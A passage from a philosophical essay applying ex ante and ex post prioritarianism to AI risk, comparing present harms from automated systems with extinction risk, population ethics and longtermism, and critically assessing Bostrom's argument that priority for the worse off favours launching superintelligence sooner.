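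Suppose one of two people will end up at 80 and the other at 20. With the square root, the equally distributed equivalent is 45 whether we toss a coin to decide who gets 80 or choose the person ourselves. Under the first family, again with the square root, the toss still scores 45, but choosing scores 40.7. Under the second family, with weights inversely proportional to people's expectations, choosing scores only 28.8. The second family can also favour compensating someone who had worse prospects than another person but ended up equally well off, which the first family never does.

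In both families, the value of an outcome depends on what might have happened instead, so these rules can still count the fairness of a coin toss after the coin has landed. But they need a date from which to measure people's expectations, and Gustafsson's complaint that any such date is arbitrary applies here too. If the government measured expectations afresh in March, the rules' advice could still reverse. With the square root throughout, the first family treats a present harm as equal to 0.63 expected deaths when nobody knows the victims' names and 0.67 when somebody does. Both figures are higher than EEDE's 0.48, because the harm falls on people whose prospects were already poor and makes expectations more unequal. Since both also exceed 0.46, a government that used this rule would repair the benefits system in January and have no reason to regret it in March.

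## What changes when future people are counted?

Every figure so far leaves out the people who will never be born if humanity dies out. If they count, the choice between ex ante and ex post priority matters less than how a prioritarian values a life that might never begin. The simplest extension of ex post priority gives a small extinction risk about fifty times as much weight. Other extensions add no weight, or even count in favour of extinction.

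Future people cause prioritarians no special difficulty as long as the same people will exist whatever we do. In this "core case", as Adler calls it, prioritarians apply f to each person's lifetime well-being, regardless of the century they live in. Extinction falls outside the core case because it changes how many people ever live. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, offers only tentative suggestions for such cases.

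### Adding up whole lives

The total form of ex post priority adds f(w) over everyone who ever lives in an outcome, then averages over outcomes. People who never exist contribute nothing. A life at the neutral level, which is no better or worse for the person than never existing, should contribute nothing either, so f must equal zero there. The square root meets this condition if the neutral level is zero.

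Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 billion people will live after us if humanity survives, each at level 100. With the square root, each of these lives is worth 10 weighted units, so a one-in-a-million extinction risk reduces the expected total for future people by a million weighted units. The same risk reduces the expected total for the eight billion people now alive by about 19,600, roughly a fiftieth as much. One person's fall from 30 to 20 is a loss of 1.005 weighted units, so counting future people raises the number of such harms that equal the whole risk from about 19,500 to about 1,014,000.

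Present victims can still outweigh the risk, but only if there are more than a million of them. The 470,000 debts that Australia refunded would be well short of that number, even if each had belonged to a different person who dropped from 30 to 20.

The utilitarian figure is almost the same, at 1,028,000 harms, even though the future people will be so well off. Prioritarianism gives less weight to raising someone from 90 to 100, but creating a person at 100 adds every unit of well-being from zero upwards, including the early ones that count for most. With the square root, a unit in that whole life has an average weight of 0.1, about the same as a unit lost between 30 and 20.

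More curvature therefore no longer reliably helps the present victims, as it did when only existing people counted. With the fourth root, which gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does, the risk is as bad as about 1,418,000 harms. Priority would make more difference if the future people were at level 1,000 instead of 100. The utilitarian figure would then be about 10 million and the square-root figure 3.2 million. But the square-root figure would still be three times what it was at level 100, so a better future makes extinction worse on both views.

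Giving extra weight to the first units of well-being in a life worsens what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Nebel, in *Totalism without Repugnance*, states it as the claim that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. A total utilitarian would need more than a trillion lives at level 1 to outweigh ten billion at level 100. A total prioritarian who uses the square root needs only a little over 100 billion, with about a tenth of the total well-being. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* concerns this way of ranking a smaller total spread over more people as better. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, concludes that the simplest form of the view is untenable when the number of people varies, though he finds some revised forms more promising.

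### Critical levels and the trouble with −1/x

When the number of people is fixed, adding a constant to f raises every outcome's score equally and changes no ranking, but when the number varies, the constant determines which lives add value. The function −1/x is negative at every positive level, so if we summed it across people, each new life would make the world worse, however good that life was. In the example above, the loss of the future would then count as a benefit equal to 60,000 harms, far more than the risk to existing people, which equals 6,860 harms. Adding a constant can't fix this by giving a life at zero no value, because neither −1/x nor the logarithm has a finite value at zero.

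One remedy is a critical level of wellbeing, which a life must exceed to make the world better. The score of an outcome becomes the sum of f(w) − f(c), where c is the critical level. Existing people are in every outcome, so f(c) still cancels for them and affects only the lives that extinction would prevent. The table gives the number of present harms that together are as bad as the whole risk, including the risk to existing people.

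| Critical level | Utilitarianism | Square root | Logarithm | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,028,000 | 1,014,000 | not defined | not defined |
| 1 | 1,018,000 | 915,000 | 1,149,000 | 5,947,000 |
| 20 | 828,000 | 569,000 | 411,000 | 247,000 |
| 50 | 528,000 | 311,000 | 185,000 | 66,900 |
| 100 | 28,000 | 19,500 | 13,700 | 6,860 |

The strongest priority for the worse off, −1/x, gives extinction by far the most weight when the critical level is 1 and the least when it is 20 or more. A prioritarian who uses −1/x therefore has to choose a critical level before she can compare the two dangers, and a small change in that level near zero can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

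A higher critical level also makes it easier for the certain harms to outweigh the extinction risk. If the critical level is 50, then 470,000 harms would outweigh the risk on all three prioritarian functions. If it is 100, the level of future people, their lives no longer affect the ranking. If it is above about 104, removing the risk is worse than leaving it on the square-root function, because future lives then count as bad additions, and avoiding so many of them outweighs the deaths of everyone now alive.

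John Broome has objected to both high and low critical levels. If the level is low, a huge population barely above it is better than a smaller flourishing one, much as in the repugnant conclusion. If the level is high, we should prevent lives that would be good for the people who lived them. The second objection is especially awkward here because a critical level of 50 implies that the birth of someone who will live at 30, like the disadvantaged people in the reference case, makes the world worse. Someone drawn to prioritarianism by concern for these people is unlikely to want a principle that implies it would have been better if nobody like them had been born.

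The expected equally distributed equivalent, the third version of prioritarianism, also requires a decision about how to count population size. Its formula divides by the number of people in each outcome, so it ranks populations by a kind of average. With the square root, the extinction risk is as bad as about 340,000 harms. But suppose the 100 billion future people would live at level 30. The equivalent level would be 32.4 if humanity survived and 35 if it died out, so the formula would rank extinction as better, even though nobody would have a bad life. Multiplying each outcome's equivalent level by its population avoids that result, and in the original example it makes the risk as bad as about 517,000 harms.

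### Lives not worth living

All the future lives in these calculations are good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers futures that also contain lives worse than nothing. He interprets prioritarianism as the total view, with an f that equals zero at the neutral level and is concave both below and above it. Adding someone at a negative level then lowers the total by more than adding someone equally far above zero raises it. Mogensen concludes that prioritarians should be more pessimistic about the future than total utilitarians.

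The square root doesn't work below zero, so we can use a shifted version, √(x + 100) − 10, which is zero at zero. A life at 44 then contributes 2 and a life at −44 contributes −2.52. If every future person were at one level or the other, a utilitarian would welcome the future as long as fewer than half the lives were bad. This prioritarian would welcome it only if fewer than about 44% were. Mogensen counts animals' lives too, so whether this prioritarian would welcome the future could depend on how many animals people will farm and how they will treat them.

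His point supports putting present victims first only if the future contains many bad lives. It doesn't imply that prioritarians should care less than utilitarians about losing a future of good lives, and on the earlier figures they may care more. Mogensen also discusses a bleaker argument, that every new birth creates further inequalities and so makes the world worse in one respect. Prioritarians who see nothing bad in inequality itself can reject that argument's premise.

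### People who may never exist

Ex ante prioritarianism applies f to each person's expected well-being, but a future person may exist in some outcomes and not in others. If she has no level of well-being in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, her expected well-being is undefined and the formula can't be applied to her.

One could assign a possible person zero wellbeing in outcomes where she never exists. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, argue that this is coherent but mistaken. They imagine that either Jane or Kathy will exist, and that we can choose the probability of each. If both would live at 70, it shouldn't matter which probability we choose. If Jane would be slightly better off, we should make sure she exists. But counting non-existence as zero gives Kathy terrible prospects if Jane is certain to exist. So if Jane would be at 71 and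 Kathy at 70, ex ante priority with the square root would give Jane only a 50.4% chance. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey object that we don't owe Kathy a chance of existing, because a person who never exists can't have been wronged.

The zero has an even stranger effect when applied to extinction. Suppose that n people are equally likely to fill one future place at level 100. Each can expect 100/n, so the sum of their square roots is 10√n. With one candidate per place, losing the future to a one-in-a-million extinction risk counts as much as about 497,000 present harms. It counts ten times as much with a hundred candidates per place and a thousand times as much with a million, even though the same number of people would live at the same level. An f with a finite slope at zero would limit this growth, but the weight of extinction would still depend on how many people might have been born in place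 of those who are.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose using a person's expected well-being conditional on her existence. For each outcome, we consider only the people who exist in it, and we calculate each person's expectation from only the outcomes in which she exists. Suppose a couple will have either Ann or Bob, with equal probability. One option gives whichever child they have a well-being of 60. Another gives Ann 40 or Bob 80. The second option lowers Ann's conditional expectation to 40 and raises Bob's to 80, so a prioritarian has reason to choose the first. If Ann were the child in both outcomes, her expectation would be 60 under either option.

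They also give some weight to how well off people end up, and they think an egalitarian view handles this combination better than prioritarianism does. Their proposal covers choices that affect who will exist but not how many people will, so it can't settle whether extinction is bad for the future. One can extend it by applying f to each person's expected wellbeing conditional on existing, adding up the results for everyone who exists in an outcome, and averaging over outcomes. Each future person in the example would be at 100 if she existed, however likely extinction was, so her life counts for 10 weighted units, as it does ex post. Existing people keep their ex ante weight. The whole risk is then as bad as about 1,012,000 harms, compared with 1,014,000 ex post. The two versions still disagree about existing people, but this now changes the total by less than 1%.

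Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, objects to conditional expectations with a medical case. A patient who will have a child has a 55% chance of having a rare condition. If the doctor does nothing, the child will be Cat, at level 1, if the patient has the condition, and Dan, at level 81, if she doesn't. The doctor could instead ensure that the child is Cat in either case, but this would lower the child's level by one unit, to 0 with the condition or 80 without it.

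Doing nothing is clearly better, since the child has a better life whether or not the patient has the condition. But intervening raises Cat's conditional expectation from 1 to 36, because she would also exist in the fortunate case. Nebel represents Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's view by adding a person's final well-being to the square root of her conditional expectation. Doing nothing then scores 41.6 and intervening scores 42. A purely ex ante prioritarian who used conditional expectations and the square root would favour intervening more strongly, by 6 to 4.6.

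This is a serious objection to the proposal. Cat's higher expectation comes from making her the person who has a good life that somebody would have had anyway, and it is hard to see why that should be worth any loss of well-being. In a second case, Nebel adds a twin, Eve, who will exist whatever the doctor does. If the doctor does nothing, Eve will end up as well off as her sibling. Under Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's view, the difference between the twins' expectations can still count against doing nothing, even though the twins are certain to be equally well off.

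### Complaints from people who exist

Nebel's alternative, person-affecting prioritarianism, is a view about what we ought to do rather than about which outcomes are better. On this view, someone has a complaint against a choice if she would have fared better under another option and the choice didn't maximise her expected well-being, conditional on her existence. Her complaint is stronger the more she has lost and the worse off she is. We should choose the option that leaves the weakest complaints, after discounting them by their probability. If nobody has a complaint, we should choose what is impartially best.

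Someone who never exists has no complaint, so the loss of future lives gives no complaint-based reason to prevent extinction. But if the government leaves the risk in place and extinction follows, the people who are killed have complaints. If the government removes the risk, the disadvantaged have complaints instead.

Nebel's rule doesn't specify how to combine many people's complaints. If we measure each complaint by the loss in f and add them up, we get the ex post figures for existing people, and when f is the square root, it takes more than 19,500 harms to outweigh the risk. If we compare only the strongest complaint on each side, one disadvantaged person's certain loss outweighs everybody else's one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. Adding complaints is closer to ordinary prioritarianism, while comparing only the strongest will appeal to anyone who rejects adding up tiny risks.

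Nebel's view also rules out the safety levy discussed earlier, because refusing it maximises everyone's expected well-being and so gives nobody a complaint. But he acknowledges that, because of this condition, the view gives no reason to help people who will end up worse off when helping them would raise nobody's expected well-being. In Carlie and Dave's gamble, for example, neither could complain about ending up at 20.

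### Does priority weaken the case for longtermism?

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in our most important decisions, the best options are nearly always those that are best for the far future. They first assume total utilitarianism, then consider alternatives. In their view, risk aversion seems to strengthen the argument because it gives more weight to avoiding catastrophes, and much the same applies to ex post prioritarianism. They don't discuss ex ante prioritarianism.

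Their estimates of future population are much larger than 100 billion. The smallest of their six scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth for about a million years without digital minds, has 100 trillion future lives. If those lives are at level 100 and we use the square root, a one-in-a-million extinction risk would be as bad as almost a billion of the present harms. With about 800 trillion future lives, it would be as bad as more of these harms than there are people alive. Harms to present people could then outweigh the risk only if they were much worse than a fall from 30 to 20, or if the probability of extinction were much smaller.

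Greaves and MacAskill accept that this argument depends on population ethics. On many person-affecting views, preventing future lives is at worst neutral, because extinction leaves no future person worse off. But they point out that some AI catastrophes would make life worse for a large population for a very long time without causing extinction. Preventing such a catastrophe improves lives that people will live either way, so one can care about preventing it without thinking it is good to create happy people.

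For these catastrophes, priority to the worse off can matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 billion people will exist whatever happens, and that an AI catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring would lower each person's wellbeing from 100 to 90. A utilitarian would equate this risk with 100,000 present harms. A prioritarian would equate it with about 51,000 using the square root, 26,000 using the logarithm and 6,700 using −1/x, which works here because the number of people is fixed. If the catastrophe would instead leave everyone at 10, the figures would be much closer together, at 900,000 for the utilitarian and 680,000, 568,000 and 540,000 for the prioritarians, in the same order.

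A prioritarian has good reason to discount a future that would be slightly less wonderful, but little reason to discount one in which people would be miserable. Greaves and MacAskill are probably right that giving priority to the worse off doesn't defeat their argument as a whole, because even a fifteenfold reduction is small compared with the difference between 100 billion people and 100 trillion.

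### Would the population recover?

Longtermists often consider extinction uniquely bad because humanity could recover from any smaller disaster. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023, published as a book chapter in 2025), Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption against economists' models of population. They assume that social value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, no matter when people live them, and note that both total utilitarianism and total prioritarianism support this.

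One way to compare dangers is to divide the percentage of future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it eliminates all current and future lives. If governments already spend their money where it saves the most current lives, a donor who also cares about the future can do the most good by preventing the dangers with the highest ratio. In an example from Alexandrie, a catastrophe kills 10% of people. If the population partly recovers, less than 10% of future lives are lost, so the ratio is below 1 and preventing extinction is a better use of the donor's money. Without any recovery, preventing extinction no longer has this advantage.

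Only one of Alexandrie and Eden's models clearly predicts recovery after a disaster that kills people but spares everything else. In this Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the population returns to its old limit. In a second model, social norms determine how many children people want, and a population that has lost half its members stays half as large as it would have been. In a third, the Barro–Becker model, labour becomes scarce and wages rise, which makes children more affordable but also means that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising them. With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden chose, the lost income outweighs the greater affordability after large disasters, and the proportion of future people lost is larger than the proportion of people the disaster killed.

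If a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in the same proportion, none of the models predicts recovery. The survivors have the same wages and wealth per person as before, so they have no new economic reason to raise larger families.

This affects the comparison with present harms if those harms kill. With 100 billion future people and eight billion people now alive, a permanent proportional loss means that each death today prevents 12.5 future lives. A faulty AI system that killed 8,000 disadvantaged people would then prevent as many future lives as the one-in-a-million extinction risk does in expectation. Because those 8,000 deaths would be certain, counting future people would no longer favour preventing extinction. But counting them would add no weight to a wrongful accusation or a false debt that lowers somebody from 30 to 20 without affecting how many children people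 have.

All of these models are hard to rely on over thousands of years, and Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about their estimates. Their argument gives a longtermist reason to take some deaths among the living as seriously as extinction, provided that the effects of those deaths on population last, but it doesn't make extinction any less bad.

### Reasons that don't depend on the future

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on the premise that the loss of future generations would matter overwhelmingly. Most people don't care enough about whether future generations exist to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, so a democratic government couldn't keep such a policy in place. On the figures above, for example, with 100 trillion future lives, total ex post priority would let hundreds of millions of disadvantaged people fall from 30 to 20 to remove a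 one-in-a-million risk. Shulman and Thornley still want governments to pay for projects that mainly help the far future, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, when people now alive are willing to fund them.

Their main argument, however, rests on the interests of people now alive. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value this benefit at $646 billion or more, using $7 million per life and a steep discount because the benefits come later. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if nobody else counts.

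This is a strong argument for spending more on prevention than governments do now. But it shows only that the benefits exceed the costs, and a prioritarian also wants to know what else the money could do for people who are badly off. The package would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at roughly $80,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that distributing bednets in malarial regions saves a life for about $4,000. A government may have special duties to its own citizens, but a prioritarian who counts everyone now alive equally would need another reason to prefer the package to the bednets.

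The comparison may differ for AI alone. Greaves and MacAskill assume, conservatively, at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million risk would cost about $100 million and prevent 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. The same money would save about 25,000 people with bednets. But if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, removing the same risk would cost $2 million, which would save about 500 people with bednets. Even someone who gives no weight to future lives could then have good reason to prioritize preventing extinction. Whether she should depends mostly on how likely she thinks extinction is and how much the spending would reduce that risk.

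## Do the worse off gain most from faster AI development?

The comparisons so far count only AI's harms, which makes slowing it down seem to have no downside. But advanced AI might also cure diseases and end poverty, and people who are old, ill or poor would gain the most. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes that priority for the worse off is a reason to develop AI faster. Whether he is right depends on the version of prioritarianism. In the examples below, ex ante prioritarianism supports his conclusion, but ex post prioritarianism sets the highest acceptable extinction risk lower than utilitarianism does.

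### Surgery for everyone

Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of future lives extinction would prevent. In this paper he leaves them out and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

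In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

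This break-even risk depends heavily on the assumption that success adds centuries of life. If success added only 20 years, the risk would be 33%. Bostrom's later models discount future years by 3% a year, which on his formulas lowers the figure from 97% to 44%. If life after a launch is also twice as good as life now, the figure rises to 72%. It falls to 61% if people also get diminishing returns from additional good years. He models this by raising each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, based on estimates from health economics.

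Those figures compare launching now with never launching. A later launch could be safer, but more people would die waiting for it. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times if safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it.

| | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
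| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the actual system. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

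### Less to lose and less time to wait

The best launch date varies from person to person. With an initial risk of 50% and the assumptions of the table's top row, the best wait is almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left to live, but about four months for someone with ten, who may not live to see a later launch. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom infers that a prioritarian should favour an earlier launch than a utilitarian would.

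Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap. He is replying to the objection that poor countries can wait for AI because their populations are young.

A harder question is how a person's age affects how well off she is. Bostrom considers four answers.

| Who counts as better off | Effect of priority on the launch date |
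|---|---|
| People with more years left | Earlier |
| People who have already lived longer | Pulls towards later |
| People with longer total lifespans | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who reach about 70, after which more years add little | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects both of the answers that favour waiting. One counts only the years someone has already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. The other answer holds that a life is full at 70. Bostrom argues that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two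 thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The prioritarianism discussed so far judges whole lives, so the measure of how well off people are that fits it best is total lifespan, together with the quality of those years. Bostrom thinks that people of about 80 are the worst off in rich countries on this measure, because the young can expect decades of medical progress even without superintelligence. But this ranking depends on how long people can expect to live. If a launch fails, a child ends up with a far shorter life than an 80-year-old, and ex post prioritarianism gives that difference great weight. Bostrom's argument about age is therefore much stronger under ex ante prioritarianism.

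### Prospects or outcomes?

Bostrom never says whether priority applies to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. He introduces priority as a preference for outcomes in which a given benefit goes to the worst off, but then weights people's interests by how badly off they would be without superintelligence.

Suppose a poor person has a lifetime well-being of 30 without superintelligence. A failed launch would leave her at 20 and a successful one would raise her to 200. A better-off person has 70 without superintelligence and would end at 35 if the launch failed or 200 if it succeeded. All these levels are illustrative. The table gives the highest risk of failure at which a launch is better for each of them, considered alone.

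| | Ex ante | Ex post, square root | Ex post, logarithm | Ex post, −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 94% | 90% | 82% | 63% |
| Better-off person | 79% | 70% | 60% | 39% |

The poor person's limit is higher than the better-off person's in every column, so Bostrom is right that the worse off have reason to accept more risk. Failure takes only a third of her well-being and half of his, but that only partly explains the gap. If failure also took half of hers, leaving her at 15, her limits would be 92%, 84%, 73% and 46%, still higher than his.

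But ex post priority lowers both people's limits, because it gives the most weight to the low levels that follow a failure and the least to gains as levels approach 200. With −1/x, even an unlimited benefit couldn't raise the limits above 67% for the poor person and 50% for the better-off one.

The decision to launch applies to everyone, so people's claims have to be combined. If half the population is like the poor person and half like the better-off one, the highest acceptable risk is as follows.

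| | Utilitarianism | Square root | Logarithm | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 87% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| EEDE | 87% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Ex post | 87% | 81% | 73% | 55% |

In this example, Bostrom's claim that priority favours speed holds on the ex ante version and EEDE but fails on the ex post version. On the ex ante version, stronger priority gives more weight to the poor half and raises the limit towards theirs. EEDE gives almost the same results because everyone shares the risk. On the ex post version, the poor half also get more weight, but stronger priority adds caution about bad outcomes, which lowers the limit by more than the poor half's greater willingness to take the risk raises it.

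Bostrom comes closest to the ex ante/ex post distinction in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commenter pointed out that his simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that choosing the victims by lottery would equalise people's chances but leave their outcomes radically unequal.

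The two deals also differ under EEDE. If everybody starts at 70, EEDE with the square root permits up to a 79% chance that everybody ends at 35, but permits a launch that is certain to kill people only if no more than 70% of them die. The limit is 70% for both deals under ex post priority, and 79% for both under ex ante priority if nobody knows who the victims will be.

### A person's own caution

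Diminishing returns and priority are separate reasons to favour the poor, as Parfit's remarks about money showed. In Bostrom's example, a rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred-dollar bill might help him as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian may still think the poor person should get it.

The same two reasons can favour giving an extra year to someone whose life will be short. If her own good increases with the 0.74 power of her remaining years, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much to her as 40, not 35 times. The 97% limit then falls to 93% for utilitarians and prioritarians alike, because the adjustment concerns how good the years are for her. The limit stays at 93% for an ex ante prioritarian choosing for her alone. An ex post prioritarian who also applies the square root to her good lowers it to 73%. As Otsuka warned about the aunt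 and her nephew, this may count the same caution twice if the estimate of 0.74 already reflects how people feel about gambling with their lives.

Even if the function represents diminishing returns, the stage at which one applies it matters. Bostrom averages over ordinary deaths, then applies the function, then averages over whether the launch succeeds or fails. The people in his model are therefore cautious about an AI catastrophe but not about dying early from other causes. A prioritarian could apply f at the same stage. Her view would then be ex post about the launch and ex ante about everything else.

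### Whose choice is it?

Some critics reject the calculation even before priority for the worse off is considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He rejects a launch on such terms as paternalistic and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He is also angry that Bostrom can disown the conclusion by calling it the result of only one perspective.

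Jan Kulveit raised similar objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from her. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, which Bostrom conceded was plausible.

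Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, attacked the restriction to existing people. He said that by this reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that working out what follows from different theoretical positions can be valuable, and he had already told Kulveit that he does not endorse the paper's position as the whole truth. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents as simply the right way to think about superintelligence.

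Many prioritarians accept that someone choosing for others should respect those people's own attitudes to risk. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If the poor are as cautious as everyone else, it would be odd to impose a gamble on the whole world on their behalf.

### Would the gains reach the poor?

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives until a successful launch gets the longer life. He accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats who benefits, as opposed to when, as outside the paper's scope. Who benefits is one of the facts that matter most to a prioritarian.

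A LessWrong commenter listed several ways the poor could miss out on the new treatments, including capture by elites, slow distribution and the exclusion of whole countries. The commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

Suppose a successful launch gives the poor person only a one-in-ten chance of reaching 200 and otherwise leaves her at 30. Her limit then drops from 94% to 63% on the ex ante version. On the ex post version it is 46% with the square root, 32% with the logarithm and 15% with −1/x. These limits are all lower than those for a better-off person who is sure to benefit. She has more reason than he does to accept the risk only if her chance of sharing in the gains is above 22% on the ex ante version, or on the ex post version above 27% with the square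 root, 32% with the logarithm or 38% with −1/x.

Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world, although he is writing about AI that falls short of superintelligence. Superintelligence might make treatments cheap enough for everyone, but a prioritarian argument for haste needs a reason to expect this, and the paper only assumes it.

### Medicine without superintelligence

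The poor person's limit also depends on what would happen to her without a launch. If ordinary medicine and economic growth would raise her to 100 anyway, her limit falls to 56% ex ante, and to 43%, 30% or 11% ex post.

Bostrom takes this possibility seriously. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. One commenter objected that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. The objection seems right, because his case for an early launch is strongest if nothing else will save the people who are dying now.

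In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the commenter quetzal_rainbow proposed cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as a safer route to the same benefits. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later. But he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen, since hardly anyone does now, and noted that research on ageing has been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

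### Outcomes worse than death

In these models, the worst outcome of a launch is that everyone dies. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argued that a worse outcome is possible, in which a few powerful people make superintelligence obey only them and hold everyone else in servitude forever. Another commenter replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did all work better than people. Others thought some powerful people would still want to dominate the rest.

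This possibility affects ex post priority far more than ex ante priority. Suppose one failure in ten would reduce the poor person's lifetime level to 1, which is much worse than if she had died at 20. Ex ante, her limit falls only from 94% to 93%. Ex post, it falls from 82% to 73% with the logarithm and from 63% to 20% with −1/x. The 20% figure is partly due to the steepness of −1/x near zero, but any prioritarian who cares about how people end up should want to know how likely such outcomes are. People with little power are the most likely to suffer them, and Bostrom recommends speed in the interest of these same people.

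### People whom AI harms now

A person whose well-being an automated system lowers from 30 to 20 belongs to the group that Bostrom's argument is supposed to help. But protecting her usually doesn't depend on when superintelligence is launched. A government can repair a benefits system, for example, without delaying superintelligence.

When the checks that would protect her also slow development, even short delays matter a great deal if a launch is sure to succeed and help everyone. About 7,100 people die every hour. If each of them would have lived to reach 200 without the delay, instead of ending at 70, an hour's delay is as bad as about 40,700 present harms under ex post prioritarianism with the square root, 18,300 with the logarithm and 3,950 with −1/x.

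On the same assumptions, delaying the launch also sacrifices a lot for a small reduction in extinction risk. To remove a one-in-a-million chance that the launch kills everyone, an ex ante prioritarian would accept a delay of at most about an hour and a half, and an ex post prioritarian who uses −1/x would accept nearly three hours. But these assumptions are the most favourable to speed. People would lose much less by waiting if the launch would probably fail or would benefit only a few people.

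Benefits to other people also do nothing for the person who is harmed. Suppose faster development would certainly take her from 30 to 20 but give her a new chance of reaching 200. Her own prospects improve only if that chance is above about 6%. An ex post prioritarian choosing for her alone would require more than 10% with the square root, 18% with the logarithm and 37% with −1/x. Ex ante prioritarianism requires the smallest chance because it gives priority according to expected wellbeing. For the same reason, it lets a small chance of a wonderful life weaken the claim of someone who will probably end up badly off.
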